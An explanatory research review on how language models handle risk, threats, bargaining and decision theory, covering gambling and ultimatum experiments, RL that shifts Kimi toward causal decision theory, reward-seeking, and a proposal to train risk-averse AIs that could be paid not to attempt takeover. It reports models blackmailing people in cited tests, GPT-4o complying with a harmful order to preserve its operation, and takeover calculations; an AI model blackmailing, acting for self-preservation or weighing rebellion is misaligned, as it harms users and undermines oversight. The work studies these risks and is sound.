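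In half the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model chose how much to bet. With fixed bets, the models went bankrupt in at most 3.1% of games. When they chose their own bets, the rate ranged from 5% for Gemma-2-9B to 72% for LLaMA-3.1-8B. After a single loss, models that chose their own bets increased the share of their remaining money that they bet by an average of 58%. With fixed bets, that share rose by 10%, only because the balance had shrunk.

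The freedom to choose allows larger bets, but that was not the main cause. The researchers gave LLaMA-3.1-8B one additional freedom at a time.

| Betting rule | Games ending in bankruptcy | Average bet | Average rounds played |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 every round | 2% | $67.80 | 1.0 |
| Model picks one bet, up to $70, and keeps it | 5% | $36.60 | 1.9 |
| Model picks a new bet each round, up to $70 | 85% | $30.90 | 15.9 |
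| Model picks a new bet each round, up to $100 | 80% | $31.10 | 15.1 |

LLaMA went bankrupt most often when it could revise its bet after a loss. Its average bets were smallest under that rule, but it kept playing until the money ran out.

Telling a model to set its own target also raised the risk of bankruptcy, from about 19% to 36% in a second task where models repeatedly chose between money-losing investments. The targets didn't work as stopping points, because the models raised them during play in about half of the games with this instruction.

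Some of this behaviour looks like a failure to work out or apply the expected value. Lee and colleagues added a statement that the game loses money on average and that stopping immediately is best. When models chose their own bets, the share of games ending in bankruptcy fell from 32% to 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 15% to zero for Gemma, and from 82% to 47% for LLaMA. But the statement is also a hint about what the experimenter wants, so these falls don't prove that the models had misunderstood the odds.

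The investment task gives better evidence about attitudes to risk, because its safest and riskiest gambles had the same expected loss. In the version for open models, one gamble offered a 50% chance of 1.8 times the investment and another a 10% chance of nine times. Both lose 10% on average, so expected value favours neither. Without the instruction to set a target, LLaMA picked the riskiest gamble in 21% of its decisions and Gemma in 1%. Among the commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it in 88% and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2%. The riskiest option came last on the commercial models' menu, so Gemini's result may partly reflect a tendency to choose the last item.

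It is unclear whether any of this holds for newer models. The six tested are small or inexpensive models from 2025 or earlier, and the study leaves the most capable systems to future work. The six show no clear trend by release date. GPT-4.1-mini went bankrupt less often than the older GPT-4o-mini (6% against 21%), but Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the newest, went bankrupt in 48% of the games where it chose its bets. The reasoning models' results on single gambles suggest that current systems would recognise a losing machine more reliably, but they don't establish what those systems would do after several losses while pursuing a target they had set themselves.

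### The longest shots that researchers have tried

The lowest probability in these experiments is 10%. Researchers do not appear to have systematically tested whether language models accept Pascalian bets, which offer a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. The nearest substitute is the St Petersburg game, whose prize doubles with every coin toss. People usually offer only a few dollars to play, despite its infinite expected value.

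Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, for the most they would pay. Most of the models had to answer without extended reasoning. At one randomness setting, 25 models gave a finite amount, with a median of $20. At the other, 26 did, with a median of $10. These bids look much like human caution.

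The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, which reduces its expected value to $21. In this version, 25 or 26 of the 28 models bid in line with that figure. At the setting where the median bid for the original game was $10, at least 11 models must have bid more for the limited game, even though the original pays at least as much however the coin lands. No stable attitude to risk explains this. The models may have learned that a small number is a sensible answer to the famous puzzle, and calculated the expected value only when it was finite.

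In another version, a model had $10,000 and could play 100 times at a price it chose. About half the models offered $100 per game, the most they could afford. That offer follows from the game's infinite expected value, but a player who made it would lose most of the money more than nine times out of ten. Models that seemed cautious in the original game would stake everything on a rare large prize in this one. Huang and colleagues also told models to imagine being human, which left the pattern of responses unchanged in 65% of the comparisons.

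The limited game provides some evidence about how a model treats small probabilities. Its largest prize is about $1 million, with a chance of roughly one in a million, and a model that bids $21 gives that chance its full weight. But agents that respond very differently to Pascal's mugging would all bid the same amount. The agents compared below value each dollar equally, apart from the limit stated.

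| Agent | Ge and colleagues' gambles | Value of the 20-toss game | Value of the unlimited game | Pays $1 for a 10⁻²⁰ chance of $10³⁰? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Follows expected value | $21 | Infinite | Yes |
| Utility capped at 10¹² | Follows expected value | $21 | About $41 | No |
| Utility capped at 10²² | Follows expected value | $21 | About $74 | Yes |
| Ignores outcomes with a probability below 10⁻¹⁵ | Follows expected value | $21 | $49 | No |

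All four agents calculate correctly, and neither ordinary gambles nor the 20-toss game can distinguish them. The unlimited game could in principle, but the models' usual bids of $10 to $20 are too low for any of the four. Better arithmetic would bring a model closer to the figures in one row, but it would not determine which row the model should follow.

A mugging also differs from a lottery because nobody states the odds. A model that refuses a mugger may be ignoring a small probability, or it may consider the mugger's claim even less likely than the experimenter assumed. To distinguish these, an experimenter could ask the model for its probability separately, then vary the size of the prize while holding that probability fixed. The experimenter would also need to disguise the story, because a model that recognised Pascal's mugging might repeat a published answer, as Claude Mythos 5 may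 have done with XOR blackmail.

### Models as the targets of threats

In the best-known experiments on AI and blackmail, the model makes the threat. Futurism describes tests of 16 models, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which models from several developers were willing to blackmail people. These tests examine only whether models make threats, which does not show how they would respond to one. Kokotajlo's argument about commitment races suggests that agents that look only at future consequences would both threaten the weak and give in to the determined.

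*Do LLMs Have a Conscience?* comes closer to making the model a target. It put GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 into 102 fictional corporate roles, each with a goal such as maximising revenue. When a user asked for help, the model chose between an answer that served the user and a harmful one that served the company. The conditions included a baseline and a notice from the chief executive, in some cases with a threat to shut the model down. In one case GPT-4o had to recommend a harmful service to a depressed user, and wrote that it was compelled to comply "to ensure my continued operation".

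The scenario is a poor test of whether a model gives in to extortion, even though that sentence reads like an example of it. The chief executive is the model's boss, so the model might obey the order even without a threat. *Do LLMs Have a Conscience?* also gave the model a corporate goal that already favoured the harmful answer. And a company might gladly shut down a product that ignored instructions, which by Parfit's distinction would make the notice a warning rather than a threat. To measure the effect of a threat, researchers would need to compare responses to the same order from the same person with and without one.

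The scenarios that Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues wrote to test surrogate goals are a cleaner test of how models respond to threats, because the threatener is an outsider with no authority over the model. But the models' original responses varied too much to summarize as a single rate of giving in, and none of the models is recent. There is therefore no good estimate of how often a current model would give in to an outsider's threat.

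An extorter also needs to predict its victim, and there is some evidence that greater capability doesn't always make a model harder to predict. In *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a program to steer models towards one of two imaginary planets by deciding when each would yield gold coins. The program had to make 25 rewards available on each planet over 100 rounds, so it could influence the models only through timing. GPT-3.5's choice of the target planet rose from 30% to 68%, and GPT-4's from 57% to 93%. GPT-4 was the more capable model, but it changed its choices less after a failure, which made it easier to predict. The program offered rewards and never made threats, so the experiment tested predictability, not willingness to give in to an extorter.

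A direct test could use the extortion game with a demand of 40 and threatened harm of 60. The experimenter would tell the model what share of threateners act regardless of its policy, and vary that share. Even if both calculated every payoff correctly, a model that decides case by case would pay at every level, while one that chooses the better policy would refuse when the share is below two thirds and pay when it is above.

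### The ultimatum game

Bargaining experiments are the closest substitute for such a test. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money and will never play again should accept any positive amount. Human proposers usually offer 40% to 50%, partly because people often reject offers they find insulting.

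In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models play both roles with sums from $10 to $10,000, and asked each responder for the lowest share it would accept.

| Model | Average share offered | Lowest acceptable share, on average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 12% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 33% | 16% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 36% |
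| Mistral 7B | 62% | 47% |

The smallest models demanded the most, and GPT-5 mini came closest to the textbook answer in both roles. Six models from five developers are too few to separate the effects of size and training, and the averages hide large changes within a model. Llama 3.2 insisted on about half the money when advising a person but would settle for almost nothing when it played for itself against another AI. The lowest share DeepSeek and Gemma would accept fell by about six or seven percentage points each time the sum grew tenfold, while GPT-5 mini's minimum hardly changed.

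The opponent's identity also mattered. DeepSeek demanded more from human proposers than from AI ones, while Llama 3.3 demanded less. As a proposer, Llama 3.3 gave away nearly everything when it played for itself against another AI, but recommended much smaller offers when it advised a person. The models often justified generous offers as a way to avoid rejection. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training models to be helpful assistants also contributed.

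A model could consistently accept a low offer and refuse extortion. In both cases, an agent that refuses gives up something now and may gain only if others expect the refusal. But a responder who accepts 1% of $10 is ten cents richer than if the two players had never met, whereas a victim who pays an extorter is poorer.

The two games also differ in who can cause harm. In extortion, the person making the demand must decide whether to carry out the threat after a refusal, while in the ultimatum game the responder destroys the money by refusing. A responder who announces that it will accept no less than 47% is making something like a threat, since carrying it out would hurt both players. Mistral's high threshold might therefore better indicate how it would make demands than how it would resist them.

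GPT-5 mini's low threshold is a good answer to the game as the prompt describes it, but the best threshold depends on what the proposer knows. With $10 to split, if the proposer offers 5% without knowing the responder's threshold, a responder with GPT-5 mini's average threshold gets 50 cents, while one with Mistral's rejects the offer and gets nothing. If the proposer knows the threshold in advance and offers just enough to meet it, the responder gets about two cents with GPT-5 mini's threshold and about $4.70 with Mistral's. The prompts didn't specify whether the proposer could predict the responder, so the experiment shows that GPT-5 mini can find the usual solution to a single encounter, but not which policy it would choose if others could see that policy.

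## Interventions: changing a disposition in one model

Two language models that bargain differently usually also differ in size, training text and developer, so comparing them can't show which of these differences affects how they bargain. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing one disposition in a single model and checking that its capability stays the same. If the model then chooses differently but predicts, plans and completes tasks as well as before, its capability didn't determine the disposition.

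An experiment that changes a model's disposition has to measure its capability before and after the change. If training makes a model refuse more threats but also lowers its mathematics scores, the model may be refusing only because it has become worse at working out how much harm each threat would do. The experiment on surrogate goals came close to changing the disposition alone, because further training changed how GPT-3.5 responded to threats but barely changed its test scores.

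Even a perfect experiment of this kind shows only that two dispositions are possible at one level of capability. Far more capable systems might still converge on one of them, and the experiment can't show which disposition ordinary training would produce.

### Training Kimi against copies of itself

The most direct intervention on a model's decision theory comes from *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 32 short games against copies of itself. In one game, two stallholders at a fair each choose whether to hold or cut their price, and the other stallholder is the same model with the same instructions. Each gets 1 point if both hold and nothing if both cut. If only one cuts, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1.

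Kimi answered each game 16 times at every training step. An answer's score was the average number of points its choice would earn against the other 15. Training then made answers with above-average scores more likely and below-average ones less likely.

Suppose 8 of the 16 answers cooperate by holding the price. Each cooperator faces 7 other cooperators and 8 defectors, so it scores (7 × 1 − 8 × 1)/15 = −1/15. Each defector faces 8 cooperators and 7 other defectors, so it scores (8 × 2 + 7 × 0)/15 = 16/15. Defectors score above the average of 1/2, so training reinforces defection, although every answer would have scored 1 if all 16 had cooperated.

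| Cooperators among the 16 | Cooperator's score | Defector's score | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 15 | 0.87 | 2 | 0.94 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

In every mixed group, defectors score 17/15 more than cooperators, while the group's average equals the share of its members that cooperate. Training therefore pushes the model towards defection, even though every copy scores worse when all defect than when all cooperate. This happens because the algorithm compares answers within a group while holding the other answers fixed, much as causal decision theory (CDT) compares acts. An algorithm that rewarded the groups with the highest averages would favour cooperation in the same game.

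After 70 steps, Kimi's attitudes had changed as well as its play. When the researchers asked 1,000 times for its favourite decision theory, it named causal decision theory (CDT) 3.4 times as often as before. On the 130 attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with evidential decision theory (EDT) to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. The change spread well beyond the kind of game that caused it. Only 3 of the 24 questions were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies, while 7 involved a predictor and 8 involved several parties.

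After training, Kimi answered just under 90% of DTBench's capability questions correctly, so it could still identify what each theory recommends. But the post gives this score only for the trained model, so training may have slightly reduced its capability. DTBench also doesn't test skills such as programming.

Kimi's written reasoning also suggests that it changed its conclusion without losing its understanding. In an early answer to the stallholder game, Kimi argued that two identical models would choose alike, so it should hold the price. In an answer from the last step, it again noted that the other stallholder would reason identically, but concluded that both would slash the price.

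EDT can also recommend defecting against a copy, so defection is not always a sign of CDT. Two copies cooperate with the same probability, but each makes its own random choice. If a model thinks this probability must be either 0% or 100%, it can infer its copy's choice from its own, and EDT recommends cooperating. If it knows the probability is 50%, its choice gives it no further information about its copy's, and EDT recommends defecting. A model that considers every probability equally likely should also defect under EDT. It would expect its copy to cooperate with probability 2/3 if it cooperated itself and 1/3 if it defected, so cooperating is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of a point and defecting is worth 2 × 1/3 = 2/3.

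Half of the 32 games are also a poor test because a lone defector in them gets 10 points instead of 2. If every copy cooperates with probability p, each earns 9p − 8p² points on average. This average peaks at about 2.5 points, when p is about 56%, compared with 1 point if every copy always cooperates. An agent that chooses the best policy for all its copies would therefore defect fairly often in these games. For both reasons, Kimi's answers to questions about decision theory are better evidence of a change in attitude than its moves in the games.

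The researchers designed the experiment to produce the effect with few resources, and they think developers are very unlikely to train models on games that so closely resemble the twin prisoner's dilemma. Realistic tasks with several agents would probably push towards CDT more weakly and less consistently, though developers might use far more of them. The researchers have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in commercial training. The result also comes from a single model. A more informative experiment would train a second copy of Kimi with rewards that favour cooperation, then check whether the two copies had similar capabilities and opposite attitudes.

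### Whether reward-seeking models will follow CDT

In a March 2026 Redwood Research post, Alex Mallen gave a more general reason to expect CDT. The argument concerns reward-seekers. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as a system that wants high reward on the current episode, meaning the training task it is working on.

Mallen starts from the fact that most reinforcement learning algorithms select for actions that cause high reward. In a twin prisoner's dilemma, the model's choice varies at random between attempts while its policy stays the same, so a particular choice carries no information about what the copy did. Defecting therefore appears to earn more reward, as it did in Kimi's training.

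That doesn't guarantee a model that follows CDT everywhere. The model might only pretend to follow CDT during training, or acquire some other tendency that happened to earn reward. But Mallen thinks a model that seeks reward on the current episode will probably follow CDT in new situations too. Suppose it sometimes gave up reward in one episode because this was evidence that copies in other episodes would do the same for it. It would score lower on that episode, and training would gradually remove the habit. Mallen predicts that the remaining reward-seekers would defect against their copies and break promises that nothing forced them to keep.

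Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a way to test whether training produces reward-seekers, described in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. Researchers train a model on artificial documents that describe what its grader likes and what some other authority, such as its users or the law, likes. They repeat this with versions of the model from different stages of reinforcement learning, to see whether it becomes more inclined to please the grader. In December 2026, the pseudonymous researcher vigji tried the method on Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and could not reproduce the effect that Højmark and colleagues had found. Reinforcement learning may therefore produce reward-seeking in some models and not in others.

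Mallen's prediction seems to conflict with the trend on DTBench, where more capable models agree less with CDT. The prediction and the trend could both be right if most current models are not reward-seekers, or if models have had little training that punishes cooperation with copies. When a model solves a mathematics problem alone, for example, CDT and EDT recommend the same actions, so rewarding correct answers does not directly favor either theory. DTBench also records what models endorse, while Mallen's argument is about what they would do to get reward.

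If better reasoning turns models away from CDT, the trend should continue in future models even if they get more competitive training against copies. If Mallen is right, such training should reverse the trend in models that care about reward, however well they reason. The Kimi experiment fits Mallen's prediction better, but it doesn't show that Kimi seeks reward, because training can reinforce a way of reasoning in a model that has no such goal.

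### Steering how models share money

Researchers can also change a model's choices without retraining it. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), economists at the US Federal Reserve and Stanford, tried to change how models share money in this way. They used the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other must accept the result. A player who cared only about money would keep all of it. Most of the models, which had downloadable weights and were fairly small, offered close to half.

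Cook and colleagues described this behaviour with a standard formula in which people dislike unequal outcomes. When a player has more than the other, its utility is

U = own money − β × (own money − other's money),

where β measures how much it dislikes being ahead. With $10 to divide, keeping everything is worth 10 − 10β and an even split is worth 5. The player therefore splits the money if β is above 0.5 and keeps it all if β is below 0.5. The models' estimated aversion to inequality was greater than experiments usually find in people.

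The researchers then tried three ways of changing the models' choices. They reworded the problem to hide its social context, for example by presenting it as a currency exchange. They told models to adopt personas with particular demographic or social characteristics. They also used control vectors, which alter a model's internal activity in a direction associated with a concept. Rewording and control vectors reliably moved models towards keeping more money, while personas had less effect.

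A new prompt leaves a model's weights unchanged, so it doesn't remove any of the model's abilities. But the prompt may change how the model interprets the task rather than how much weight it gives to fairness. For example, someone who would split a windfall equally with a stranger has no reason to give half their money to a currency dealer. Control vectors avoid this problem because the prompt can stay the same, but they may impair other abilities. To rule that out, researchers would need to compare the model's scores on ordinary tasks with and without the vector.

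A large change in behaviour may also come from a small change in values. In the simple version of the formula, a player with a β of 0.55 gives away half the money, and one with a β of 0.45 gives away nothing. A player with a β of 0.9 also gives away half, but it would take a much larger change in β to alter that behaviour.

Steering worked less well when decisions came in a sequence. In a simulated job search, models received wage offers and had to accept one or keep looking, and the researchers used these choices to estimate the models' patience. The choices were less consistent than in the dictator game, and the models' apparent preferences were more fragile. The models also recognised some of the economic literature behind the tasks, so they may partly have been repeating textbook answers.

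### Measuring dispositions separately from capability

An experimenter who changes a model's disposition needs to measure how far it has moved. Ordinary test scores are unsuitable because they measure capability, and more capability is nearly always better, whereas a model can have too much or too little of a disposition. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) presents a measure that allows for both kinds of failure. The paper uses "propensity" to mean a systematic tendency in a model's behaviour.

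One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 (expected value $15) and a 1% chance of $500 (expected value $5). A very cautious agent picks the first option and a reckless one picks the last. Only an agent between these extremes picks the second, which has the highest expected value. On a scale where higher numbers mean more caution, the researchers place the acceptable range between −3 and 1.

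If θ is the agent's position on the scale, and l and u are the ends of the acceptable range, its probability of success is

P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The first σ is small when θ is too low, and the second is small when θ is too high. The number a controls how quickly the probability of success falls near the ends of the range, and A scales the highest probability to 1. With a typical choice of a, an agent with θ = −1 almost certainly succeeds on this question, one with θ = 1 succeeds about 54% of the time, and one with θ = 3 about 4%. Without an upper limit, the formula becomes a standard one for measuring ability, in which a higher θ always makes success more likely.

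The researchers wrote easy questions so that lack of ability would rarely cause a wrong answer. For example, a model might choose between a red pot of $100 and a blue pot of $101. Even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. They also measured risk aversion, introversion and a model's tendency to give answers on subjects it knows nothing about. They pushed models from six families in both directions on each scale.

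Positions estimated from one set of questions predicted how the models behaved on others. Combining propensities with capabilities also predicted success better than either did alone. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the approach to more propensities, using system prompts, or standing instructions, to move a model along each scale. These results support the view that capability scores miss dispositions. But a model that acts recklessly when told to may be good at following instructions, which is itself a capability, so the experiments provide weaker evidence about the dispositions models have by default.

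The method also needs a standard of success. For risk, the standard is expected value, so an unusual attitude to risk counts as a mistake. That is reasonable for an investment adviser whose client wants the highest average return. The method would not help compare two agents that cap their utility at 10¹² and 10²², because neither cap is correct.

### Training AI systems to avoid risk

Developers might be able to make a model safer by changing its attitude to risk. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training systems to value each additional unit of resources, such as money or computing power, less than the one before. This is meant to protect people if a system acquires harmful goals despite its developers' efforts. A sufficiently cautious system would prefer a probable small payment to a risky attempt to take over the world, so people could pay it to cooperate.

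The proposal recommends a utility function of the form

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the system's wealth in dollars and α measures its aversion to risk. The value of wealth rises towards 1 but never reaches it. With α = 0.01, the system prefers $40 for certain, worth 0.33, to a 50% chance of $100, worth 0.32. Like the agents with a low cap on their utility, it would also refuse Pascal's mugger.

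Suppose a rebellion would succeed with probability s and bring unlimited wealth, and that failure would leave the system with nothing. If it cooperates, it expects to receive a promised payment x with probability q. Cooperation is better when q × u(x) is greater than s, which requires

x > −ln(1 − s/q)/α.

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance of receiving payment | Payment needed if α = 0.01 | Payment needed if α = 0.000001 |
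|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | $12 | $118,000 |
| 50% | 90% | $82 | $811,000 |
| 50% | 51% | $394 | $3.9 million |
| 99% | 95% | No payment is enough | No payment is enough |

A system that valued wealth without limit and was indifferent to risk would demand more than half the universe to give up a 50% chance of taking it over. The cautious system would accept as little as $394, which Forethought converts to about 10 cents a day, even when it barely trusts the offer. The table also shows the proposal's main limit, which is that it fails for any system that considers a successful takeover at least as likely as payment. Extremely powerful systems may well think this. Forethought hopes people could make deals with weaker systems first and use their help to make later ones safe.

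Too much caution can make a system prefer stealing to cooperating. A system with an α above about 0.07 would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. But developers could afford the payments across a wide range of α, from 0.000001 up to that level. Forethought gives this as a reason for optimism, along with the ease of checking whether a model has made the cautious choice.

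Lukas Finnveden had earlier argued more broadly for finding out which properties of AI systems people can easily influence. Developers who fail to give a system the final goals they intended may still be able to shape how it handles risk or treats other agents. Risk aversion looks like a good candidate because getting it roughly right would be enough. Attitudes to decision theory may be another, since 70 steps of training noticeably changed Kimi's.

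The case for risk-averse systems rests mostly on calculations and on comparisons with people, who are usually cautious with their own money and rarely try to take over the world. Forethought recommends that companies start by measuring how risk-averse their models are and testing ways to change this. It expects risk-averse systems to remain useful, much as hedge-fund traders are cautious with their own wealth but have bonuses that encourage them to take more risk with the fund's.

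Paying a hostile system could help it rebel. Forethought replies that small payments would add little to the power such a system already had, just as a dictator's gifts of expensive wine don't make it much easier for generals to stage a coup. Outsiders might also offer the system more money to work for them, but it might trust them less and suspect a test. Training a model to be cautious could also change the rest of its character. Text about cautious people might include many who are timid, unambitious or easily satisfied, and the model could pick up those traits too. Changing several dispositions at once would make the results harder to interpret and less safe.

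A more basic difficulty is that caution about small sums need not extend to enormous ones. An agent whose utility is the square root of its wealth also prefers $40 to a 50% chance of $100, since √40 is about 6.3 and half of √100 is 5. But its utility has no upper limit, and it would demand a guaranteed quarter of the universe to give up a 50% chance of controlling all of it. Training on modest gambles might produce this agent or one whose caution extends to enormous sums, and developers couldn't safely offer a system a real chance to take over the world to find out which they had.

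### Whether a new disposition lasts

Developers usually keep training a model after changing one of its dispositions. Whether the change lasts depends partly on whether it affects the model's later rewards. Further training in mathematics might leave a preference for CDT alone or change it only as a side effect. Training that rewarded cooperation between copies would work against that preference. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring such pressures, which could replace some of this guesswork with predictions about which traits will spread.

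The researchers who trained Kimi suggest that developers might easily override a preference for CDT by training for the attitudes they want. They also discuss how a cooperative model could stay cooperative in games that reward defection. If it always follows the policy it would want every copy to follow, all 16 answers in the original game cooperate, and training has no defection to reinforce. But if a lone defector gets 4 points instead of 2, the best policy for all the copies is to cooperate 75% of the time. Some answers will then defect and score above average, so a model that can't randomise reliably may drift towards always defecting.

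A disposition that persists through further training can still change when the model reflects on it. After its training, Kimi called cooperation in the twin prisoner's dilemma irrational in 18 of 20 answers, up from none. But when asked whether LessWrong, a forum where many users favour cooperation, recommends irrational behaviour in that game, it said no all 20 times, as it had before training. In its reasoning, it seemed to conclude that cooperating was rational after all. An attitude that depends so much on the wording of a question may not withstand much thought, though this experiment didn't test what Kimi would choose to become.

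Forethought thinks the risk aversion it recommends is reflectively stable. This is plausible for an agent that really has the utility function. Such an agent would refuse to become indifferent to risk for the same reason the capped agents refused to change their caps.

The result is different if training has only taught the agent a habit. Suppose it still wants as many paperclips as possible but has learned to be cautious when offered gambles for money. On reflection, it would see that its caution gets it fewer paperclips, and it would drop the habit if it could. Forethought expects training to change the final goal instead, because an agent that misjudged what money could buy, or acted against its own goals, would do badly at other tasks. But an agent could still do well at those tasks if it were cautious only in situations that resemble its training. Researchers could test for this by disguising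 the gambles, raising the imagined stakes far beyond those used in training, and asking the agent whether it would keep its caution if it could remove it.
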